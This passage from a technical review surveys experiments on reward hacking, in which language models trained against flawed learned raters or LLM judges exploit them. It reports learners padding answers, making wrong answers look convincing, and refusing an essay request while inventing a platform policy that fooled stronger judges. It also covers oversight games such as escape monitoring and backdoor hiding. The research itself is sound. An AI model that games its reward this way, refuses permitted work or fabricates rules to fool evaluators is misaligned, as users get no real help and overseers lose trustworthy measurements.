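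In four of the six runs with exploitation, the learner ended up worse on its task's benchmark than before training. On the health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. With the other two biases it exploited there, it kept only part of the gain, finishing at 44.4 and 43.2. The judge was almost seven times the learner's size, but these results are not evidence against large raters, because the experimenters had built the biases into the judge.

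### A judge that scores plausibility

Planted flaws are narrow and easy to count, but Zhou argues that LLM judges have a much broader weakness. A judge that sees an answer but no reference solution can only score how correct the answer looks, so any wrong answer that looks right is a potential exploit.

How far the judge's verdicts can drift from the truth depends on how often the learner is wrong. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

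gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. In Zhou's run without written reasoning, the limit was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. With written reasoning, the limit was 16 points and the gap reached 9.

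The limit follows from simple arithmetic, so it holds for any rater. Zhou found that training pushed the gap close to this limit when the learner was usually wrong. Starting accuracy was a good predictor only because accuracy hardly changed during those runs. In the small example, accuracy falls from 60% to 5%, and the largest possible gap grows from 40 points to 95. A learner that starts out accurate is therefore safe only as long as training does not reduce its accuracy.

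Zhou had untrained judges rate the learners' wrong answers from before and after training. An 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 44% of the earlier answers and 93% of the later ones. Judges with 4 and 14 billion parameters accepted 65% and 60% of the earlier answers, and both accepted 89% of the later ones. The learners gave about as many wrong answers as before, but these had become more convincing. The accepted ones were shorter on average than before and set out faulty arithmetic neatly, so the learners were not simply exploiting a preference for long answers.

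Selection can produce the same effect without training. In another test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked one program per problem. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed their tests was 20 percentage points for programs taken at random and 59 points for the judge's picks. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

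Chance also affects whether training finds a judge's errors. Zhou repeated the training with a 12-billion-parameter model from another family, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The judge's acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of the runs and did not rise in the other two.

Zhou's remedy of making the judge commit to its own answer first works because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. In a version used for training, the judge solved each problem without seeing the learner's answer and accepted only a match. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over the runs. But the protection depends on how well the judge can solve the problems itself, which is the learner's job, rather than just rate answers. On the coding problems, committing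 first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly. Adding more judges is not an easy substitute, since judges from different model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

### Which defects do harm

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared different kinds of defect on one task with an exact gold standard. An access-control program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The learner, a model with 4 billion parameters, explains the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. The gold standard gives credit for naming the relevant features and deducts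 it for naming others.

The experimenters degraded this rater in several ways. Before training, they measured how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They then trained the learner against each version for 150 steps. The learner's gold-standard score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Defect in the rater | Wrong preferences before training | Gold-standard score after training |
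| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores superfluous ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is stated correctly | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
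| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 30.8% | 0.641 |
| Confuses closely related features | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The two raters that overlooked unnecessary features led the learner to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. This is exploitation in the full sense, because one of these raters gave the final learner 0.940 on new cases even though the learner's gold-standard score had fallen to 0.667.

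The rater that checked only the decision gave the learner little to learn from. The learner nearly always stated the decision correctly, so every answer in a group got full marks and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Once random misreading reached 15% per feature, enough to corrupt about 80% of explanations, it lowered quality about as much as padding did. But the score from the misreading rater fell too, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. Defects that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little or no harm. A rater using outdated access rules produced learners at 0.875 and 0.840, and an LLM judge produced one at 0.865.

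Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these runs, in which the damage is proportional to the share of wrong preferences times the share of steps from which the learner learned anything. At the same value of this product, raters that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as raters that underestimated it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software and several other changes. The rater that ignored padding did some damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. In the repeat, the ratio between overestimating and underestimating raters was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

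The damage was about 0.22 in the original runs but between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new ones, and none of the explanations the experimenters tested accounted for the difference. The raters' order also changed. In a matched pair of new runs, the rater with 13.2% wrong preferences did more damage than the one with 20.8%. A developer can therefore use this kind of audit to detect that a rater overrates some reachable behaviour, but not yet to predict how much quality the run will lose.

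### What a more capable learner samples

A learner that becomes more capable at the same task gives the rater fewer wrong answers to accept. Lyu and colleagues' results on easy problems and Zhou's high-accuracy runs suggest that this reduces exploitation. In the small example, though, starting the learner at 90% correct answers instead of 60%, with the flawed type still at 2%, delays the takeover only from 16 rounds to 18.

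A more capable learner can also produce exploits that a weaker one cannot. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the format bias spread slowly, apparently because the required format was hard to write. When asked directly for the format, the learner produced it in 66% of attempts, against at least 95% for the other three features. A better writer would not have had this problem. Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave one learner more preparatory training, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. The damage from the rater that ignored padding rose from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. They changed nothing else, so this is the cleanest comparison of the effect, although it involves only one small model.

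A more capable learner's wrong answers may also be harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside reinforcement learning, in which a rater judged answers without seeing reference answers. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the rater rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

Whether a learner exploits its reward depends on its earlier training as well as its ability. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, exploited their reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size hardly did so.

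On a fixed task, then, greater ability has opposing effects on exploitation. But developers rarely keep the task fixed. They tend to give better models harder problems, where accuracy drops again but the errors are still convincing, and this combination favours exploitation most.

### When a proxy cannot be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about proxy rewards, such as a rater's score. It calls a proxy hackable if some change in the learner's behaviour would raise its average proxy reward and lower its average true reward. If the learner can mix its possible behaviours in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all those mixtures exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards is the same whatever the learner does.

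A rater can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable, meaning that a learner can raise its score while its true quality falls. Suppose there are three possible answers, X, Y and Z, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rater scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. A learner that gives X 70% of the time and Z 30% of the time averages 0.7 in both quality and score. If it switches to always giving Y, its score rises to 0.9 but its quality falls to 0.5. To prevent this, the rater would have to score Y exactly halfway between X and Z.

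On the strict question, the theorem means practically every rater has a flaw of this kind. It does not mean training will find the flaw or that the loss will be large. In the example, the learner with the highest possible score always gives X, which is also the best answer, so a long enough run could end at the best answer. The theorem also depends on the learner being free to choose any mixture. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of behaviours, there are always useful proxies that differ from the true reward but cannot be hacked.

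### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The paper treats the rater's score as true quality plus an error, and concludes that whether the penalty protects depends on how common very large errors are among the starting model's answers.

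An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If that chance is 1/t², one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A learner could give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by at least 1,000, while its KL divergence from the starting model would be about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the same change in behavior would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats.

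Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and no more true quality than that model. Experimenters often plot quality against KL divergence, but with such errors a small divergence would not indicate safety. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high true quality as the developer relaxes the penalty.

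Neither result settles what will happen with an actual rater. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found that they appeared light. A judge that outputs a number between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can exceed 1. But the reassuring result requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and a judge that scores plausibility breaks that condition, since the answers it overrates most are wrong. In the small example, the flawed type takes over even though scores are between 0 and 1.

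The heavy-tailed result shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training would reach it. The learner still has to sample the answers that policy would give. At 256 answers per step, a learner would need about four billion steps to produce a one-in-a-trillion answer by chance, so it could reach one only through a series of more common errors that each raised its score.

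## What larger raters, more data and reasoning achieve

To try to make a rater withstand the learner for longer, a developer can make the rater larger, train it on more comparisons, or have it reason before scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested rater size with a design that later experimenters have copied.

### A reward model in place of people

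Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model served as the frozen rater for a learner with 1.2 billion parameters, so the raters ranged from 1/400 of the learner's size to two and a half times its size.

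They optimised against each rater in two ways, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The learner writes n answers to a prompt, and the experimenters keep the one the rater scores highest. Like reinforcement learning, this moves the output away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

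With both methods, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues set the starting score to zero, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted the curves with two formulas:

best-of-n: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the rater's errors then lower it. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

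### Where quality peaks

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. Quality falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

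The table shows the results for invented values of β, with α fixed at 1. Quality is in standard deviations of the gold-standard score.

| Method | β | d at peak | KL divergence at peak | Quality at peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 5.0 | 25 nats | 2.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 nats | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 |

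In the first row, quality peaks when the rater chooses among about 1,400 answers. Halving β moves the peak to about 200 billion answers, far more than anyone would sample, so over-optimisation would no longer matter in practice. In reinforcement learning, cutting β by a quarter multiplies the distance d at the peak by 2.3. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This means d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so the peak would come after about 2.3 times as many steps.

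β fell roughly logarithmically with rater size, so each tenfold increase in size lowered it by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all raters. A larger rater therefore didn't make the learner improve much faster at first, but it let the improvement last longer and reach a higher peak. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with rater size.

A KL penalty made the learner stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

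### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

As the result on light-tailed errors by Kwa and colleagues suggests, random noise alone would not produce a peak. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real.

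Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the rater's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the rater may learn to reward length, and the learner may write answers far longer than any in the data. On this interpretation, β falls with size because larger raters score unfamiliar answers more accurately. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

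### A larger learner against the same rater

Gao and colleagues also compared learners with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a rater with 12 million. Both the KL divergence at which the gold-standard score peaked and the gap between the rater's score and the gold standard were almost the same for the two learners. If a more capable learner found a rater's errors faster, the larger one should have peaked at a smaller divergence. The larger learner started better and gained less from training. A rater with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

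This is evidence against the idea that a rater must keep pace with its learner, but two learner sizes are too few to show a trend. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a rater deliberately and warned that the formulas might fail for learners that can. Later experiments, including Wang's, vary the learner and the rater together.

### What more comparisons buy

With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, raters of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger raters did not cross the threshold much earlier, which Gao and colleagues noted contradicted other findings inside OpenAI. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help.

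New comparisons can also come from answers that the learner writes during training. Suppose that a developer retrains the rater at regular intervals, so that the learner covers the distance d in k equal stages. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final quality is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

Under this formula, using two stages instead of one would add 1.2 to the peak of 1.8 in the third row of the table. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and it must fail for large k because its last term grows without limit.

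They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they conclude that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

The argument assumes that the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. Choosing the best of m answers takes roughly ln m nats, so a budget of K nats limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, under this assumption, give no information about any others. If a share p of those answers is relevant to the current prompt, the learner can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers,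 which limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can bring the gain close to it.

A developer should therefore increase the budget K in step with ln M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one leads the learner to start optimising the rater's errors. Extending the safe budget by one nat takes 2.7 times as many comparisons. Extending it by ten nats takes 22,000 times as many, so a developer who started with 100,000 would need 2.2 billion. The gain in quality grows more slowly still, as the square root of the budget. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

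Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and raters with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the raters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest quality that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest rater, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and ln M explained 99.0%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. The difference between the two logarithmic formulas was statistically significant for the larger raters when the comparisons contained no errors, but the two were often too close to distinguish when the comparisons were noisy. If ln M is the correct formula, doubling the gain would still require squaring the number of comparisons.

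The experiment has two limitations. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts. They also chose among or reweighted answers that a model had already written instead of training a learner. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a developer can't apply the recommended budget directly to a training run.

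### Judges that reason before scoring

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can still use more computation for each judgment. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that output a score immediately with judges that reason in writing first. As the gold standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then with reinforcement learning to improve their scores. They then used the judges to train three learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

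Every learner trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached their own judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold-standard score fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard score generally peaked higher and fell later, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty again failed to prevent the fall.

By contrast, with the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising to the end of training. The table compares them with three other judges. Agreement equals 100 when a judge's scores on a fixed set of answers perfectly match those of gpt-oss-120b.

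| Judge | Reasons first | Agreement | Gold-standard score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | no | 87.8 | low |
| 14 billion, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | no | 89.7 | low |
| 8 billion, no distillation | yes | 86.0 | low |
| 4 billion, distilled | yes | 85.9 | high |
| 8 billion, distilled | yes | 89.3 | high |

Agreement did not predict which judges would fail, since the judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest did not. Lyu and colleagues also found static accuracy to be a poor predictor. The judge that had learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b failed too, so reasoning alone was not enough to prevent failure.

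The gold-standard score rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the learner, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was by then getting its high scores with a trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a platform policy. It then wrote a line suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The gold-standard judge accepted the policy as real and gave the answer a 9. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. The judge's instructions already told it to look for answers designed to win a high score, and several further changes to those instructions did not help.

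The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama learner won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, which placed it above much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5. It won only 39% on harder prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers won 86%. That version invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. The two Qwen-based learners did worse on the benchmark.

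These results make it hard to say how much protection reasoning gives. An experiment can detect exploitation only where the rater and the gold standard disagree. Distillation made the small judges reason like gpt-oss-120b, and they apparently came to share its weaknesses. When the learner found an error that both its small judge and gpt-oss-120b made, the experiment recorded an improvement, even though a user who wanted an essay got a refusal.

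There is better evidence that reasoning delays exploitation. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, quality still fell, but from a higher peak and less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart. Among judges with 8 billion parameters, exploitation decreased as reasoning increased from about 43 tokens per answer to about 200 and then to nearly 1,000. This protection takes a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues needed as many processors to run a reasoning judge as to train the learner.

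A model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both far more capable, without training against either. This is also direct evidence against premise 3, that a smarter rater has all the information it needs.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

A rubric divides a judgement about quality into many small ones, which should be easier to get right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to separate two possible causes of failure, a judge applying the rubric wrongly and the rubric leaving out something important.

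They trained a learner with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. Their gold standard was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of each. As with Wang's judges, size did not reliably predict accuracy. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss agreed with the panel on 90% of the medical criteria, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed on only 62%, because it accepted far too much.

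Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the learner's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low, because a credit did not count as wrong if even one panel member accepted it.

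The judges made three kinds of mistake, about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made all three kinds in almost the same proportions.

The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The learner trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The learner trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level, finishing at 0.316.

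Making the learner larger did not change how exploitation developed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and learners of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger learners received higher scores from the panel. This result fits Gao and colleagues' comparison of two learner sizes, but each setting had only one run.

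Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the peak without a panel. At each checkpoint, they had the learner write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the learner comes to meet the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

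Such omissions caused the failure that remained under the strong judge. On medical questions, the three panel models preferred the trained learner's answers to the starting model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

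About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9% went to being accurate or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The learner came to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the link between the rubrics' balance and these answers is a correlation, and that they did not test whether a different balance would prevent the problem.

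A stronger judge still helped. On medical questions, overall quality, as judged without the rubric, fell by 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1.0 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. But the learner's higher score on HealthBench may partly reflect the same padding, because about three quarters of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics is also for things an answer should contain.

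The rubric-free verdicts are also open to question. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on overall preferences between two answers. For the rubric-free comparison, they also instructed the panel's models to count false claims and score conciseness, which would tend to penalize long answers. People might have minded the extra length less.

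### Whether exploitation ever disappeared

None of these experiments found a rater that was free of exploitation. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, β declined logarithmically with rater size, but nothing in the data supports extending that trend to the finite size at which β would reach zero and quality would never fall. Any remaining flaw in the rater would make β positive again. Liu and colleagues obtained curves that kept rising, but the answers that produced them were refusals.

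The evidence is more encouraging on the weak question, whether quality keeps improving for as long as a developer needs. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score peaked at about step 250 of 475 with the weak judge and near the end with the strong one. As measured by the rubric, the stronger judge nearly doubled the useful length of the run. A developer who used the stronger judge and planned to stop at step 450 would have avoided most of the damage from judging mistakes. The learner would still have picked up the habits that the rubric rewarded because of what it left out, even if the judge had applied the rubric perfectly.

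## Whether the gap matters or only the rater's own skill

In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge that held up better was the more accurate one, so it was also further ahead of the learner. The result could therefore fit either what Wang calls the gap account, in which the judge's lead over the learner matters, or the judge account, in which the judge's own quality matters. A developer who plans to train a stronger learner next needs to know which is right, because every improvement in the learner requires a better judge under the gap account, while one good judge can serve a whole series of learners under the judge account.

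### One formula for both accounts

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a guard and an adversary, who is usually the more capable of the two. They use Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings determines the odds. The guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − guard's rating)/400)),

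so a guard 400 points below its adversary wins one game in eleven.

These ratings apply only to one game and one role. Each model also has a general rating, which comes from people's votes on chatbot answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, between a floor where the model cannot play and a ceiling where it cannot improve. On the sloping part,

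guard's lead in the game = constant + m × (guard's general rating) − n × (adversary's general rating).

If the slopes m and n are equal, only the difference between the two general ratings matters, as in the gap account. If n is zero, the adversary's general ability makes no difference, as in the judge account. Cases between these two are also possible.

The effect of general ability differed across the four games that Engels and colleagues tested. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, here the guard, picks one. On the main set of questions, judges did better when they had higher general ratings, but debaters did not. The pattern was similar in a role-played scenario where one AI tries to escape from a company and another monitors it. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved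 faster. The adversary gained more than the guard only in a game about backdoors, where one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. Even there, stronger adversaries did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't reliably predict whether oversight will succeed unless one also knows the game. Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points if the guard used a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

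In these games the adversary plays from a prompt and does not learn between games. A learner in reinforcement learning makes thousands of attempts and keeps what scored well, so its slope could be steeper than the slope measured in these games.

### Crossing learners with raters

Suppose an experimenter trains one learner against four raters, and the better raters resist exploitation for longer. This shows that the rater's skill matters, but not whether the learner's skill does too. Making the rater 100 points better also widens its lead over the learner by 100 points, so we would expect the same result whether the gap matters or only the rater's own skill. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to change the learner. Gao et al. and Mahmoud et al. did so and found that exploitation developed in much the same way with larger learners.

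A crossed design varies both the rater and the learner, so it can include pairs of runs in which one rater is better but the other has a larger lead over its own learner. The rater with the larger lead should hold out longer if the gap account is right, and the better rater should if the judge account is right.

Wang built an incomplete grid of this kind. He trained the 0.5-billion-parameter learner against seven judges and the 1.5-billion-parameter learner against five, with two to four runs for each of the 12 pairings. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Before training against a judge, the smaller learner solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one solved 61%.

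For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers at the start. He then tracked the share of wrong answers that it accepted, and rescaled this as

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate).

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 21.8% of the larger learner's wrong answers, and later about 54%. The fooled fraction is this rise divided by the largest rise possible, which gives 0.32/0.78, or 0.41. The plateau, the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, measures the extent of exploitation. The onset, which measures how early exploitation begins, is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold in two consecutive five-step windows.

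Wang defines the capability gap as the log-odds of the judge's initial AUC minus the log-odds of the learner's initial accuracy, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). He picked two pairs of runs to compare before he ran the 3-billion-parameter judge. All four judges in the table are Qwen models.

| Learner | Judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Onset at 0.5 | Onset at 0.3 | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
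| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | step 26 | step 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | step 90 | step 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | step 19 | step 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | step 37 | step 23 | 0.65 |

In the first pair, the judge with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner and accepted far more wrong answers by the end. The second pair showed the same pattern, with a factor of 1.9. Both results contradict the gap account. The factor of 3.5 probably overstates the difference, because the threshold of 0.5 lies just above the plateau of the 7-billion-parameter judge, so whether a run crosses it is partly luck. At the lower threshold, the factor is 2.6.

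### The same judge with two learners

Four of the judges trained both learners, which gives a more direct view of n. On the gap account, exploitation should start sooner with the larger learner. At the 0.3 threshold, it started later with three of the four judges: at step 17 with the larger learner and 14 with the smaller for the smallest Qwen, 23 and 17 for the middle one, and 34 and 19 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With the largest Qwen, it started at step 45 with the larger learner and 49 with the smaller, a difference well within the margin of error. At the 0.5 threshold, exploitation of the largest Qwen did start sooner with the larger learner, at about step 90 instead of 190, but this judge's fooled fraction barely reaches that threshold.

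The smaller learner may have found the judges' errors faster because it was wrong more often, which gave those errors more chances to show up. With learners this weak, that effect may outweigh the tendency of more capable learners to make more convincing mistakes.

Across all 12 pairings, a higher AUC tended to come with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between plateau and gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. But with only 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations was uncertain, and neither AUC nor gap was clearly correlated with onset. Wang therefore does not claim to have separated the accounts statistically.

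AUC also depends partly on the learner. All four shared judges had a lower AUC on the larger learner's answers than on the smaller one's, by between 0.01 and 0.07. The judge account, as Wang tests it, therefore already includes some influence from the learner. His data are evidence against also subtracting the learner's problem-solving ability.

Size was a poor substitute for either measure. Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, though for OLMo the margin of error on the difference reached zero. But with the same small learner, judges from different families with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

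Wang held out the larger Llama and both OLMo judges to test whether measurements made before training could predict the plateau. A formula based on AUC ranked the three correctly, and its predictions were off by about 0.1 on average. Random guesses would get the order right one time in six, so this is weak support.

### What the small grid leaves out

Only one of Wang's judges, a Qwen3 model, was smaller than its learner. Exploitation began at step 18 with this judge and at step 17 with the Qwen judge that was as large as the learner. The plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97, respectively. These results show no sign of a gap effect, but both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so a weaker judge had little room to do worse. The smaller judge also came from a newer model generation and used a different prompt format. It solved nearly as many problems as its learner, so the two differed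 little in capability, which is the gap the argument is about.

No judge raised a learner's held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points at any point in training. With the weakest OLMo judge, the small learner's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The runs therefore show how quickly and how badly judges fail, but not how long a rater can keep improving a learner, which is what a developer wants to know. Wang's gold-standard runs link the larger learner's lack of progress to the judges, but they don't establish that link for the small learner.

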